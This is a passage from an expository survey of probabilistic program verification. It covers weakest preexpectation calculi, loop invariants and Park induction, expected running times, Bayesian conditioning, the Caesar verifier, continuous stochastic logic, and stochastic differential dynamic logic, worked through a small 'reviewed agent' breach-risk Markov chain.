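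Open choices also let a designer state tolerances. *A generalisation of stationary distributions, and probabilistic program algebra* (McIver, 2001) specifies a machine that has at least a 2/3 probability of working at the next step if it works now, and at least 1/2 if it is broken. At each step, the specification allows either a coin flip that gives exactly the minimum probability for the current state or a move that certainly leads to "working". In the long run the machine works at least 3/5 of the time. This guarantee holds for every actual machine within the tolerances, because removing options from a scheduler can't lower the minimum.

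### The rules

The calculus computes the weakest preexpectation $\mathrm{wp}(C)(f)$ from the text of the program $C$:

| Program | Weakest preexpectation of $f$ |
|---|---|
| $x := E$ | $f$ with $E$ in place of $x$ |
| $C_1; C_2$ | $\mathrm{wp}(C_1)(\mathrm{wp}(C_2)(f))$ |
| $\{C_1\}\,[p]\,\{C_2\}$ | $p \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_1)(f) + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{wp}(C_2)(f)$ |
| $\{C_1\}\,\square\,\{C_2\}$ | in each state, the smaller of $\mathrm{wp}(C_1)(f)$ and $\mathrm{wp}(C_2)(f)$ |
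| if $(b)$ $\{C_1\}$ else $\{C_2\}$ | $\mathrm{wp}(C_1)(f)$ where $b$ holds, $\mathrm{wp}(C_2)(f)$ elsewhere |
| while $(b)$ $\{C\}$ | the smallest $Y$ that equals $\mathrm{wp}(C)(Y)$ where $b$ holds and $f$ elsewhere |

The order of the statements determines what the scheduler can observe. If a fair coin sets $x$ to 0 or 1 before the scheduler sets $y$, the rules give a guaranteed probability of 0 for $x = y$. If the scheduler sets $y$ first, they give 1/2.

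The minimum has a price, since guaranteed values no longer add up. After $\{y := 0\}\,\square\,\{y := 1\}$, the guaranteed probability of $y = 0$ is 0 and so is that of $y = 1$, but one or the other is certain. Morgan and McIver replace additivity with an inequality they call sublinearity. For non-negative numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\mathrm{wp}(C)(af + bg \ominus c) \;\ge\; a\,\mathrm{wp}(C)(f) + b\,\mathrm{wp}(C)(g) \ominus c,$$

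where $\ominus$ is subtraction that stops at 0. Every program satisfies this, and every transformer of expectations that satisfies it corresponds to a program in He's model. With $a = b = c = 1$ it yields a rule for "and". If a program guarantees $A$ with probability 0.9 and $B$ with probability 0.8, it guarantees both together with probability at least 0.7, the same kind of bound that Nilsson had found for a single distribution.

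### Guessing the value of a loop

The rule for loops is the only one that doesn't compute its answer directly. As a pGCL program, the reviewed agent looks like this:

```
while (s = working or s = check) {
  if (s = working) { {s := check} [0.99] {s := breach} }
  else             { {s := done}  [0.8]  {s := working} }
}
```

Let $f$ be 1 if $s$ is "breach" and 0 otherwise, so that the weakest preexpectation of $f$ is the probability of a breach. Instead of solving equations, one can guess the answer and check it. Take 5/401 for "working", 1/401 for "check", 0 for "done" and 1 for "breach". One round of the loop turns the first two values into

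$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{401} = \tfrac{5}{401}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{5}{401} = \tfrac{1}{401},$$

so the guess solves the equation.

To prove an upper bound, it is enough that one round never raises any value in the guess. With 0.02 for "working" and 0.004 for "check", one round gives 0.01396 and 0.004, so the risk of a breach is at most 0.02. A guess of 0.01 and 0.002 fails because one round raises 0.01 to 0.01198. Program logicians call a guess that meets this condition an invariant, and they call the rule Park induction. In probability theory, such a guess defines a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one.

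The rule works because the true value is the limit of the probabilities of a breach within 0, 1, 2, … rounds. The probability for 0 rounds is 0 in "working" and "check", so it can't exceed the guess. If one function is at most another, this remains true after applying a further round to both. So the probability for 1 round is at most the result of applying one round to the guess, which is at most the guess. The same argument applies to every later round. Optimistic value iteration uses this test on finite models, and in a program logic the test also covers infinitely many states at once.

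For example, let the agent have $n$ tasks to finish instead of one. Each accepted piece of work reduces $n$ by 1 and sends the agent back to "working", and the loop ends at $n = 0$ or at a breach. Guess $5n/401$ for "working" and $(5n-4)/401$ for "check". One round reproduces the value for "check" exactly and turns the value for "working" into

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times \frac{5n-4}{401} = \frac{4.95n + 0.05}{401},$$

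which is at most $5n/401$ whenever $n \ge 1$. The risk over $n$ tasks is therefore at most $5n/401$, for every $n$. A model checker would need a new run for each value.

### Why lower bounds are harder

The reversed test, that one round never lowers the guess, does not prove a lower bound, since every guess passes it for a loop that does nothing forever. Adding a proof that the loop halts with probability 1 doesn't repair the rule in general either. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023), in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*, discuss a counterexample from Hark and colleagues:

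```
while (x ≠ 0) { {x := 0} [0.5] {y := y + 1} }
```

If $x$ is not 0 at the start, the loop adds 1 to $y$ once on average, so the expected final value of $y$ is $y + 1$. But the guess $y + 1 + 2^y$ also solves the loop's equation, since $\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12(y + 2 + 2^{y+1}) = y + 1 + 2^y$. If $y$ starts at 0, this guess gives 2 instead of the correct value, 1.

Unrolling the loop $n$ times shows what went wrong. The guess splits into a correct contribution from the runs that have left the loop and a contribution from the runs still inside, which uses the guess in place of the true value. The second part is never negative, so it can be ignored when proving an upper bound, but a lower bound is safe only if that part tends to 0. In the counterexample, a run is still inside after $n$ rounds with probability $2^{-n}$, but by then the guess exceeds $2^n$, so the second part stays above 1.

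Hark and colleagues obtained a sound rule from the optional stopping theorem, a result about when one may stop a random process without changing its expected value. One version requires a finite expected number of rounds and a guess whose expected change per round stays below a constant. This rules out $2^y$ but allows $y + 1$, which changes by 1 in each round. If the guess itself is bounded, the loop only has to halt with probability 1. The reviewed agent meets this condition, so 5/401 is a lower bound as well as an upper bound.

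Another option is to use the weakest liberal preexpectation, wlp, which counts a run that never halts as a success. For functions with values up to 1, the simple reversed test proves lower bounds on wlp. Schröer and colleagues use it on a protocol by Michael Rabin in which processes compete for access by tossing coins. With at least two competitors, the probability that the protocol either selects exactly one winner or runs forever is at least 2/3. Ruling out endless runs requires a separate proof of termination.

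### Expected running times

In 2016 Benjamin Kaminski, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Christoph Matheja and Federico Olmedo adapted the calculus to running times. Each step adds 1 directly to the preexpectation, so a program that loops forever has an infinite value. Counting the steps in an extra variable and computing its weakest preexpectation would wrongly give 0 for such a program, because runs that never halt contribute 0. At an open choice the rule takes the larger value instead of the smaller, so the result covers the slowest scheduler.

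If each step of the chain costs 1, the reviewed agent's expected times satisfy

$$t_{\text{working}} = 1 + 0.99\, t_{\text{check}}, \qquad t_{\text{check}} = 1 + 0.2\, t_{\text{working}},$$

so the agent takes $995/401 \approx 2.48$ steps on average. Guesses work here too. With 2.5 for "working" and 1.5 for "check", one round gives 2.485 and 1.5, which proves the bound of 2.5. The original calculus charges separately for evaluating a loop condition, for branching and for an assignment. The program above then costs 3 units a round and 1 more for the final test, about 8.44 in all.

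In *Formalising Semantics for Expected Running Time of Probabilistic Programs*, Hölzl rebuilt the calculus in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine. He proved that its answer always equals the highest expected cost in a Markov decision process constructed from the program. He then examined the published proof that a symmetric random walk without an upper barrier takes infinitely long on average to come down to 0. That proof used a sequence of guesses, one for each number $n$ of rounds. One of its equations fails for $n = 0$ and $x = 1$, where the left side is 3 and the right side is infinite.

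The theorem itself was correct, and Hölzl proved it with a different argument. Let $h$ be the expected time from 1 to 0. After one step the walk is at 0 or at 2, each with probability 1/2, and from 2 it has to come down twice, which takes $2h$ steps on average. So $h = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2h = 1 + h$, which no finite number satisfies, and $h$ must be infinite. Hölzl could not see how to derive the value $2h$ inside the calculus, so he proved it by reasoning about individual runs. Kaminski and his colleagues told him that their method could also work, but with a much more complicated sequence of guesses.

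### Programs as Bayesian models

The statement "observe $(b)$" discards every run in which $b$ is false at that point and rescales the probabilities of the others to a total of 1. A program with such statements is a Bayesian model. Its random choices express the prior, and its observations supply the evidence. The auditor who wondered whether the agent always proceeds or always rushes could write:

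```
{rush := 1} [0.5] {rush := 0};
if (rush = 1) { {s := breach} [0.05] {s := done} }
else          { s := working; the loop above };
observe (s = breach)
```

The rule for an observation multiplies $f$ by 1 where $b$ holds and by 0 elsewhere. For the auditor's program, the weakest preexpectation of "rush = 1" is therefore $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, the probability that the agent rushes and commits a breach. The probability that the observation holds is about 0.0312. The quotient is about 0.8, as Bayes' rule gave before. In general, the conditional expected value is

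$$\mathrm{cwp}(C)(f) = \frac{\mathrm{wp}(C)(f)}{\mathrm{wlp}(C)(1)},$$

where the denominator is the probability that no observation fails. Schröer and colleagues apply the formula to a program that simulates a die. Three coin tosses produce a number from 1 to 8, and an observation discards 7 and 8. The numerator is $21/8 = 2.625$, the denominator 0.75 and the quotient 3.5, the mean of a fair die. An upper bound on such a quotient needs an upper bound on wp and a lower bound on wlp. Park induction proves exactly these two, which makes upper bounds on conditional values the easier direction.

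The formula divides by wlp rather than wp because a run that never halts doesn't violate any observation. This choice changes the answer for a program that runs forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin and observes heads. The probability of halting with heads is 1/4, and the probability that no observation fails is 3/4, so the formula gives 1/3. In 2014, Nori and colleagues proposed dividing instead by the probability of halting without a failed observation, which is 1/4 here, so the answer is 1. An answer of 1/3 suits someone who doesn't know whether the program will halt, while 1 suits someone who has seen it halt.

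The quotient is sometimes undefined. Suppose a loop tosses a coin, observes heads, and repeats as long as the coin shows heads. Only the run with heads forever satisfies every observation, and that run has probability 0, so the quotient is 0/0.

### Caesar

For years these proof rules had little automation, and they came from different branches of mathematics. Schröer and colleagues built the verifier Caesar to bring them together. Caesar's input language, HeyVL, is an intermediate language, meaning that other tools can translate programs and proof rules into it. A procedure marked `proc` claims a lower bound on an expected value and one marked `coproc` an upper bound. Below is roughly how the bound of 0.02 for the reviewed agent would look, with the states numbered from 0 for "working" to 3 for "breach":

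```
coproc agent() -> (s: UInt)
  pre 0.02
  post ite(s == 3, 1, 0)
{
  s = 0
  @invariant(ite(s == 0, 0.02, ite(s == 1, 0.004, ite(s == 3, 1, 0))))
  while s < 2 {
    if s == 0 {
      var passed: Bool = flip(0.99)
      if passed { s = 1 } else { s = 3 }
    } else {
      var accepted: Bool = flip(0.8)
      if accepted { s = 2 } else { s = 0 }
    }
  }
}
```

The user supplies the guess after `@invariant`. Caesar works backwards through the program, reduces the claim to inequalities between real-valued formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. The answer is "verified", "not verified" or "unknown". A "not verified" answer often includes a state in which the inequality fails.

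Ordinary verifiers handle a procedure call by relying on the procedure's specification instead of its code. Schröer and colleagues found that the direct numerical version of this method is unsound. Their example is a procedure that aborts with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves $x$ unchanged. A caller could "prove" that the expected value of $x$ after the call is at least $x$, although it is $x/2$. The method depends on a yes-or-no check of whether the specification guarantees what the caller needs, but in a real-valued logic a failed check can leave a number between "false" and "true". HeyVL's `validate` statement turns every such number into 0.

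In 2023, Schröer and colleagues tested Caesar on 41 verification tasks from the literature, including network protocols, random walks and randomised algorithms. Caesar verified 40 of them, in 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 seconds at most. These times don't include finding the invariants, and the programs were small, with 19 to 270 lines of HeyVL.

The remaining task, a protocol that resends lost packets, exceeded the 10-second limit. It used $k$-induction, which can accept guesses that fail the one-round test. Suppose the guess is 0.02 for both "working" and "check". One round raises the value for "working" to 0.0298, so Park induction rejects the guess, but it also lowers the value for "check" to 0.004. If one keeps the smaller of the old and new values in each state and applies another round, the value for "working" becomes 0.01396, which is below 0.02, so the bound holds. Each extra round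 adds more branches to the formula, and the protocol task needed $k = 23$.

Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026) report in *Caesar* on five years of the tool's development. Caesar now warns the user when a proof rule doesn't fit the claim. For example, unrolling a loop a few times gives a value that is too low, which can refute an upper bound but not prove one. For the reviewed agent, three rounds give 0.01198, which refutes an upper bound of 0.01. Caesar can also translate some programs into Markov decision processes and use Storm to compute their expected values, which removes the need for an invariant if the number of states is finite.

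### Continuous values and long formulas

The first version of Caesar handled only discrete distributions. Programs that draw real numbers lead to integrals, which are hard for a solver even when the program is short. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) replaces each integral with a sum that bounds it from above or below. One example is again a program that estimates π from random points in a unit square, where each point hits the quarter circle with probability $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$. On a grid of 16 by 16 cells, 214 of the 256 cells contain at least one point of the quarter circle, so the probability is at most $214/256 \approx 0.836$. Caesar verified a slightly looser bound of 0.85 per point and, with an invariant, a bound of $0.85M$ on the expected number of hits after $M$ points, for every $M$.

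Simpler replacements would be unsound. If both coordinates took their mean value of 1/2, every point would be a hit. Drawing from 16 evenly spaced values instead of the whole interval may give a result above or below the true value. Batz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their bounds converge to the true value as the grid gets finer. The method natively supports only uniform distributions and coin tosses, and users still have to find the invariants. It is also a poor fit for statistical models with thousands of observations, because every observation would become part of the program, making the formulas too large.

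*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) addresses formula size. It gives the example of a program that goes through an array of $N$ numbers and, for each positive one, sets $x$ to 0 with probability 1/2. A formula that lists every case for the expected final value of $x$ has $2^N$ cases, one for each pattern of positive entries. But each positive entry halves the expected value, so only the number of positive entries matters. A decision diagram that stores identical parts once grows only with the square of $N$. For 20 entries, it has a few hundred nodes, whereas the formula has about a million cases.

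Basgöze and colleagues also use a solver to remove branches whose conditions contradict each other. In one program with 40 rounds, this reduced the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. Their verifier proved properties of a network protocol with 25 participants and of programs on arrays with hundreds of entries. The previous limit was 5 in both cases. They report that their verifier clearly outperformed Caesar on many benchmarks, but not all.

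### Comparing two runs

The rules above bound the expected value of one run of a program, but a privacy guarantee compares two runs. Suppose a survey device reports a person's true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Each report is then at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, and differential privacy limits this factor. Probabilistic relational Hoare logic, which Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and Santiago Zanella Béguelin introduced in 2009, proves statements about pairs of programs through couplings. A coupling matches the random choices of one run with those of the other while each run keeps its own probabilities. For example, a program can hide a secret bit by flipping it whenever a fair coin lands heads. If heads in the run with secret 0 is matched to tails in the run with secret 1, both runs always produce the same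 output, so the output reveals nothing about the secret. Later versions of the logic allow the matched probabilities to differ by a bounded factor, which covers the survey device. EasyCrypt, a theorem prover for cryptographic protocols, uses this relational logic. For model checking, Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour proposed HyperPCTL in 2018. PCTL compares each probability with a fixed number, but a HyperPCTL formula can quantify over two start states and compare their probabilities with each other. It can therefore require that, for any two start states that differ only in the true answer, the device is at most three times as likely to report "yes" from one as from the other.

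## Continuous time and continuous noise, from 1996

The Markov chains and programs described so far move in steps of no particular length, so a deadline can only limit the number of steps. In continuous stochastic logic (CSL), deadlines can be stated in hours or seconds. Adnan Aziz and three colleagues introduced CSL in 1996 for continuous-time Markov chains, in which a system stays in each state for a random length of time and then jumps to another.

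### Rates and waiting times

In a continuous-time chain, each transition from $s$ to $s'$ has a rate $R(s,s')$ in place of a probability. As *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) sets out, a transition with rate $r$ occurs within time $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-rt}$, if nothing else happens first. A part that fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour therefore fails within 1,000 hours with probability

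$$1 - e^{-0.001 \times 1000} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.632.$$

The part lasts 1,000 hours on average, but it is more likely than not to fail sooner, because a few parts last much longer and raise the average.

A part that has survived 1,000 hours fails within the next 1,000 with the same probability, 0.632. As in any Markov chain, what happens next depends only on the present state, so modelling wear requires an extra state, such as "worn", with a higher failure rate. Approximating a fixed delay takes even more states. Even a hundred short phases in a row, each with its own random duration, give a delay whose standard deviation is a tenth of its mean.

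If a state has several transitions, the first to occur determines the next state. Let $E(s)$ be the sum of their rates. The chain leaves $s$ within time $t$ with probability $1 - e^{-E(s)t}$, and the jump leads to $s'$ with probability $R(s,s')/E(s)$. Suppose the reviewed agent works for an average of one hour before each jump and the reviewer takes an average of 15 minutes. The rates per hour are then 0.99 from "working" to "check", 0.01 from "working" to "breach", 3.2 from "check" to "done" and 0.8 from "check" back to "working". The jumps have the same probabilities as before, so the risk of ever reaching "breach" is still $5/401$. Durations affect only formulas that mention time. *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that CSL without its time bounds is PCTL.

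### Deadlines and long-run shares

CSL attaches an interval of real numbers to "until" and "eventually". The formula $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}^{[0,1]}\,\text{breach}]$ requires the probability of a breach within the first hour to be at most 0.01. It is true of the agent in "working", where that probability is about 0.0067, but would be false without the one-hour deadline.

A second operator, $\mathrm{S}_{\bowtie p}[\varphi]$, compares $p$ with the long-run probability that the chain is in a φ-state. Suppose a repairer fixes the failing part at a rate of 0.1 per hour. In the long run, failures and repairs must balance. If $\pi$ is the long-run probability that the part works, then $0.001\,\pi = 0.1\,(1 - \pi)$, which gives $\pi = 0.1/0.101 \approx 0.9901$, so the formula $\mathrm{S}_{\ge 0.99}[\text{works}]$ is true.

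The usual way to compute a probability with a deadline is uniformisation, which replaces the chain's different rates with a single one. Imagine a clock that ticks at random moments, four times an hour on average, and let the agent move only at ticks. From "check" it moves at every tick. From "working" it moves at a tick with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays put. The waiting times keep their original distribution, but the model is now an ordinary Markov chain together with a random number of ticks. The number of ticks in $t$ hours has a Poisson distribution, so

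$$\Pr(\text{breach within } t) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{-4t}\frac{(4t)^n}{n!}\; b_n,$$

where $b_n$ is the probability that the ordinary chain has reached "breach" after $n$ ticks. Its first values are $b_0 = 0$, $b_1 = 0.0025$ and $b_2 = 0.004375$. For $t = 1$ the sum is about 0.0067. More than 17 ticks in an hour have a total probability below $10^{-6}$, so an algorithm that stops after $n = 17$ knows how large its error can be. Value iteration with its old stopping rule gave no such assurance.

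The clock has to tick at least as fast as the fastest state. If one part of a model handles 1,000 messages a second, calculating the risk of a failure within a year requires a sum over about 30 billion ticks.

When the time window starts later, the algorithm works in two phases, which *Fluid Model Checking* (2012) describes as two reachability problems. For example, to find the probability that the agent finishes during the second hour, the algorithm first computes the probability that it is in each unfinished state after one hour, which is 0.438 for "working" and 0.129 for "check". It then computes the probability of finishing within a further hour from each state, which is 0.426 and 0.848 respectively. The probability of finishing during the second hour is therefore $0.438 \times 0.426 + 0.129 \times 0.848 \approx 0.296$.

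*Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) points out that uniformisation does not preserve the operator "next". In the original chain, the agent's next state after "working" is "check" with probability 0.99, but in the uniformised chain the probability is only 0.2475, because most ticks leave the agent where it is. Tools therefore have to handle "next" separately, on the original chain.

### From a decision procedure to a usable algorithm

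Aziz and his colleagues proved in 1996 that an algorithm can decide whether a finite continuous-time chain satisfies a CSL formula. The difficulty is that the probabilities contain powers of $e$, and computing more digits can never establish that such a probability exactly equals a bound. Their proof uses results about transcendental numbers to settle these cases. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues write in *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (2011) that the procedure can be turned into an approximation algorithm, but that the computation it needs may grow faster than exponentially with the size of the formula. In 2000 Christel Baier, Boudewijn Haverkort, Holger Hermanns and Joost-Pieter Katoen gave a method that approximates the probabilities in polynomial time. PRISM and MRMC support this kind of approximate checking.

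The faster method covered only formulas with a single "until" inside each probability bound. The original logic also allowed chains of them, such as

$$\mathrm{P}_{>0.2}[\text{high}\ \mathrm{U}_{I_1}\,\text{medium}\ \mathrm{U}_{I_2}\,\text{low}\ \mathrm{U}_{I_3}\,\text{medium}\ \mathrm{U}_{I_4}\,\text{high}],$$

which a biologist might use to ask whether the concentration of a substance oscillates. In CTL one can express such a sequence by nesting, but in CSL each nested "until" would need its own probability bound, which changes the meaning. The procedure of 1996 splits a formula with $k$ stages into as many as $(k-1)^{k-1}$ parts, or 256 for the five stages here.

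That procedure also gives wrong answers on some chains. It is correct only for chains that pass through the stages in order and never return to an earlier one, which Zhang and colleagues call stratified. They repair the procedure with the product construction familiar from LTL, in which each new state records an old state and the stage the run has reached. The enlarged chain is stratified and has the same probability of satisfying the formula, and its size grows only linearly with the size of the original chain and the number of stages. Uniformisation then works for the long formulas too, and the claim that CSL is decidable holds for every finite chain.

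*A Probabilistic Logic for Verifying Continuous-time Markov Chains* (2020) presents a logic for the same models, with formulas that describe how the whole probability distribution changes over time instead of what happens on individual runs. A formula can express, for example, that the probability that the agent is in "working" drops below 0.25 within two hours (it is about 0.205 by then). Neither logic can replace the other. The correctness of the newer logic's checking algorithm depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about transcendental numbers.

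### Differential equations with noise

A continuous-time chain still jumps between separate states, while the position of a car or the temperature of a reactor changes smoothly and under constant small disturbances. The standard model of such disturbances is Brownian motion $W$. It starts at 0, its path is continuous, and its change over any period is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and a variance equal to the length of the period. Changes over separate periods are independent. A stochastic differential equation

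$$dX = b(X)\,dt + \sigma(X)\,dW$$

combines a systematic drift $b$ with noise of strength $\sigma(X)$. Over a short time $h$, $X$ changes by about $b(X)h$ plus $\sigma(X)$ times a normal random number with variance $h$.

Stochastic differential dynamic logic (SdL), introduced in 2011, extends dynamic logic to programs that combine computation with physical motion described by stochastic differential equations. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) calls these stochastic hybrid programs. They are built from assignments, tests, sequences, loops, choices between two programs with given probabilities, assignments of random numbers, and stochastic differential equations, each with a region attached. The state follows the equation until it leaves the region. One such program can model a controller that reads a sensor, sometimes gets a faulty reading, and then steers a car through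 gusts of wind.

Platzer explains the need for probabilities with the example of a channel that loses messages. If the model only leaves open whether each message arrives or is lost, the channel could lose every message forever, and no proof can exclude this behaviour. Assigning a probability to each loss gives this behaviour probability 0.

SdL follows Kozen in using numbers in place of truth values. In Kozen's logic, $\langle\alpha\rangle f$ is the expected value of $f$ at the end of the program, but in SdL it is the highest value that $f$ takes at any time during the run, so it is a random variable that differs from run to run. SdL applies expected values and probabilities to it afterwards, in statements such as $P(\langle\alpha\rangle f \ge \lambda) \le p$. The change suits questions of safety, since a check of the final position alone would miss a car that leaves its lane and returns.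 It also turns some of Kozen's equations into inequalities. For example, the highest value of $f$ during $\alpha;\beta$ may be smaller than $\langle\alpha\rangle\langle\beta\rangle f$, because that formula lets $\beta$ start at the worst moment of $\alpha$ instead of at its end.

### Measurability before meaning

A probability statement is meaningful only if the set of runs it describes is measurable, meaning that the theory assigns it a probability. In a discrete-time Markov chain, "eventually breach" is a union of countably many events, one for each step, so it always has a probability. In continuous time, "$f$ reaches λ at some time" is a union of uncountably many events, one for each moment, and the axioms of probability don't guarantee that such a union has a probability.

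If $f$ changes continuously along each run, the problem disappears, because the highest value of $f$ over all times equals its highest value over times that are fractions, and there are only countably many fractions. Platzer's survey reports a proof that every SdL term is measurable. In *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021) found an apparent error in this proof. It replaces arbitrary times with fractions even where $f$ can jump. Suppose $x$ starts at 0 and grows at rate 1 until it reaches 3, and $f$ is 1 if $x^2 = 2$ and 0 otherwise. The highest value of $f$ over all times is 1, reached at time $\sqrt{2}$, but its highest value over times that are fractions is 0.

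Roberts and colleagues repair the definition by letting a continuous program stop only at times from a countable set fixed in advance. A formula is valid if it holds for some such set and still holds when more times are added. In the example, the set can include $\sqrt{2}$. The main proof rule of SdL still holds in the new version, and its typical uses, which involve polynomials in continuously changing variables, did not rely on the doubtful step.

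### The main proof rule

Suppose a controller pulls a deviation $X$ back towards 0 while disturbances grow in proportion to the deviation:

$$dX = -X\,dt + \sigma X\,dW, \qquad X = 1 \text{ at the start}.$$

Without solving the equation, one can bound the probability that $|X|$ ever reaches 10 by tracking a function $f$ of the state, here $f(X) = X^2$.

First, one computes how fast $f$ changes on average. Over a short time $h$, a change of $\Delta X$ alters $f$ by about $f'(X)\,\Delta X + \tfrac12 f''(X)\,(\Delta X)^2$. The noise has mean 0, so it contributes nothing to the first term on average. But its square has mean $\sigma(X)^2 h$, which is as large as the effect of the drift. The average rate of change is therefore

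$$Lf(X) = b(X)\,f'(X) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(X)^2 f''(X).$$

For the controller, $b(X) = -X$, $\sigma(X) = \sigma X$, $f' = 2X$ and $f'' = 2$, so

$$Lf(X) = -2X^2 + \sigma^2 X^2 = (\sigma^2 - 2)\,X^2,$$

which is never positive if $\sigma^2 \le 2$. Then $f$ is a supermartingale, and its expected value never rises. By Dynkin's formula, a theorem that obtains expected values by adding up $Lf$ over time, this remains true if one stops the process at a random moment that does not depend on the future.

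Now stop the process when $f$ first reaches a level λ, or at some late time $T$ if it has not done so by then. On the runs that reach λ, $f$ has the value λ at that moment. On the others it is at least 0. Its expected value is thus at least λ times the probability of reaching λ, and it is at most the starting value $f(X_0)$. Dividing by λ gives

$$\Pr(f \text{ reaches } \lambda \text{ by time } T) \;\le\; \frac{f(X_0)}{\lambda}.$$

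The right-hand side doesn't contain $T$, so the bound holds for all time. This is Doob's inequality for non-negative supermartingales. For the controller, $f(X_0) = 1$, and $f = 100$ when $|X| = 10$, so the probability that $|X|$ ever reaches 10 is at most 1/100.

The SdL rule turns this argument into three conditions. At the start, $f$ must be at most $\lambda p$. Within the region of the equation, $f$ must be at least 0 and $Lf$ at most 0. If all three hold, $f$ reaches λ with probability at most $p$. If $f$ and the coefficients are polynomials, Tarski's algorithm can check the last two conditions, so applying the rule requires no stochastic calculus. The rule also has a technical requirement, which a bounded region satisfies. For the controller, the region can be $|X| < 11$, because a continuous path that starts at 1 must pass 10 before it leaves.

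Doob's inequality also confirms the earlier bound of 0.02 on the reviewed agent's risk, because the invariant for its loop starts at 0.02 and equals 1 at a breach.

### What the bound depends on

The result depends on the choice of $f$. In this example $X$ stays positive, because the noise vanishes as $X$ approaches 0, so odd powers are allowed as well:

| $f$ | $Lf \le 0$ if | Bound on the probability of reaching 10 |
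|---|---|---|
| $X$ | always | 1/10 |
| $X^2$ | $\sigma^2 \le 2$ | 1/100 |
| $X^3$ | $\sigma^2 \le 1$ | 1/1,000 |

For $\sigma^2 = 2$, the bound of 1/100 is the exact probability. $Lf$ is 0, so the expected value of $f$ stays at 1. Only the runs that reach 10 contribute to this value, because $X$ tends to 0 on the rest. For weaker noise, $X^2$ gives a valid but unnecessarily high bound.

The worked example in Platzer's survey is much further from the truth. A point $(x, y)$ starts with $x^2 + y^2 \le 1/3$, the program halves $x$, and the point then moves according to

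$$dx = -\tfrac{x}{2}\,dt - y\,dW, \qquad dy = -\tfrac{y}{2}\,dt + x\,dW.$$

With $f = x^2 + y^2$, $Lf$ is 0, and the rule shows that $f$ reaches 1 with probability at most 1/3. The true probability is 0, because the two noise terms cancel in $f$ and the point moves on a circle. The bound is loose because the rule uses only the average change of $f$. Replacing $f$ with $f^{10}$, for which $L(f^{10})$ is also 0, lowers the bound to $3^{-10}$, about 0.00002. Finding a good $f$ is the creative part of such a proof, and researchers have since trained neural networks to do it.

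### Open choices, failed programs and substitution

In the original SdL every choice has a probability. Roberts and colleagues added nondeterministic choice, much as Morgan and McIver had added it to Kozen's programs. An engineer needs it when part of a design is still undecided. In their version, an equation may also run for an unspecified time instead of stopping only at the edge of its region.

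They also introduced a third truth value, "indeterminate", for statements such as "the square root of −1 is less than 1" and for programs that fail. Suppose a controller has a rule for each of several situations, but the designer has forgotten one. In an ordinary dynamic logic, runs through the missing case may be left out, and the designer can then prove the controller safe because its description excludes the dangerous runs. Roberts and colleagues report that this mistake is easy to make in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems without noise, especially for beginners. In their logic, the safety statement is indeterminate, so the proof fails.

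Their third addition, uniform substitution, changes how a computer applies the axioms. Each axiom is a single formula with placeholder symbols, and one general rule fills them in, provided that no inserted expression uses a variable that the surrounding program changes. The prover therefore doesn't need a separate way of checking the conditions on each axiom. For the logic without noise, this technique had made it possible to replace the prover KeYmaera with KeYmaera X, which has a much smaller core of code that users have to trust. Roberts and colleagues presented their version as the theory required for a practical implementation of SdL, so by their account the logic with noise had no comparable prover in 2021.

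### A language that runs

Neves, Proença and Souza (2025), in *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation*, started with running programs rather than proving properties of them. Their small language has loops, ordinary differential equations that run for a stated time, and random numbers between 0 and 1, from which programmers can build other distributions. For example, if $u$ is such a number, $-\ln(u)/r$ is a waiting time with rate $r$, so the language can also simulate continuous-time Markov chains.

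One of their examples is a cruise controller. A car starts 50 metres behind another that drives at 10 metres per second, and once a second the controller decides whether to accelerate or brake. If the leading car's acceleration varies randomly between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, the controller can assume the worst value and remain safe. If the time between decisions is random and has no upper limit, the controller has no worst case to plan for. In a test with 50 simulated runs, collisions were improbable but did occur.

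Neves and colleagues extended Lince, an existing interpreter for hybrid programs, to run this language and plot the results. They gave the language two semantics, modelled on Kozen's two for randomised programs, and proved an adequacy theorem showing that they agree. Both semantics give the state at a given time, so they can describe a program that never halts, which has no output under Kozen's operators. For example, a loop that adds 1 to $x$ and then waits one second runs forever, but if $x$ starts at 0, it is 2 after 1.5 seconds. Neves and colleagues leave stochastic differential equations and a logic for proving properties to future work. Without such a logic, Lince can estimate how often something goes wrong but cannot prove a bound.

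### Proof or discretisation

Engineers can also cut time and space into small pieces and give the resulting Markov chain to a model checker. Platzer notes that most verification methods for stochastic hybrid systems discretise, approximate, or assume discrete time and a limited horizon. This approach has far more mature tools and doesn't require a clever choice of $f$. If $\sigma^2 = 4$ in the controller example, the rule with $X^2$ doesn't apply and the rule with $X$ gives only 1/10, but a fine enough grid would give a figure close to the true probability, about 0.032.

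But the result holds for the grid, and the step from there to the original system needs its own argument. Suppose time advances in steps of $h$ and a coin toss replaces the noise, so that each step multiplies $X$ by $1 - h + \sigma\sqrt{h}$ or $1 - h - \sigma\sqrt{h}$. The expected value of $X^2$ is then multiplied by

$$(1-h)^2 + \sigma^2 h.$$

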